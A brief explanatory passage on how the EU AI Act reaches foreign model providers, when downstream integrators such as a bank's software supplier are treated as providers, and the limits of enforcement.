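The AI Act applies to foreign providers that make a model available in the EU, including by uploading it for download there, though a provider with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine. If a provider clearly excludes the EU from its release, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the provider. A European bank's software supplier would then have to meet a provider's duties for a model it didn't train. This gives the supplier a reason to choose a model whose developer will supply the documents it needs, but it doesn't affect a criminal running the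 weights at home.
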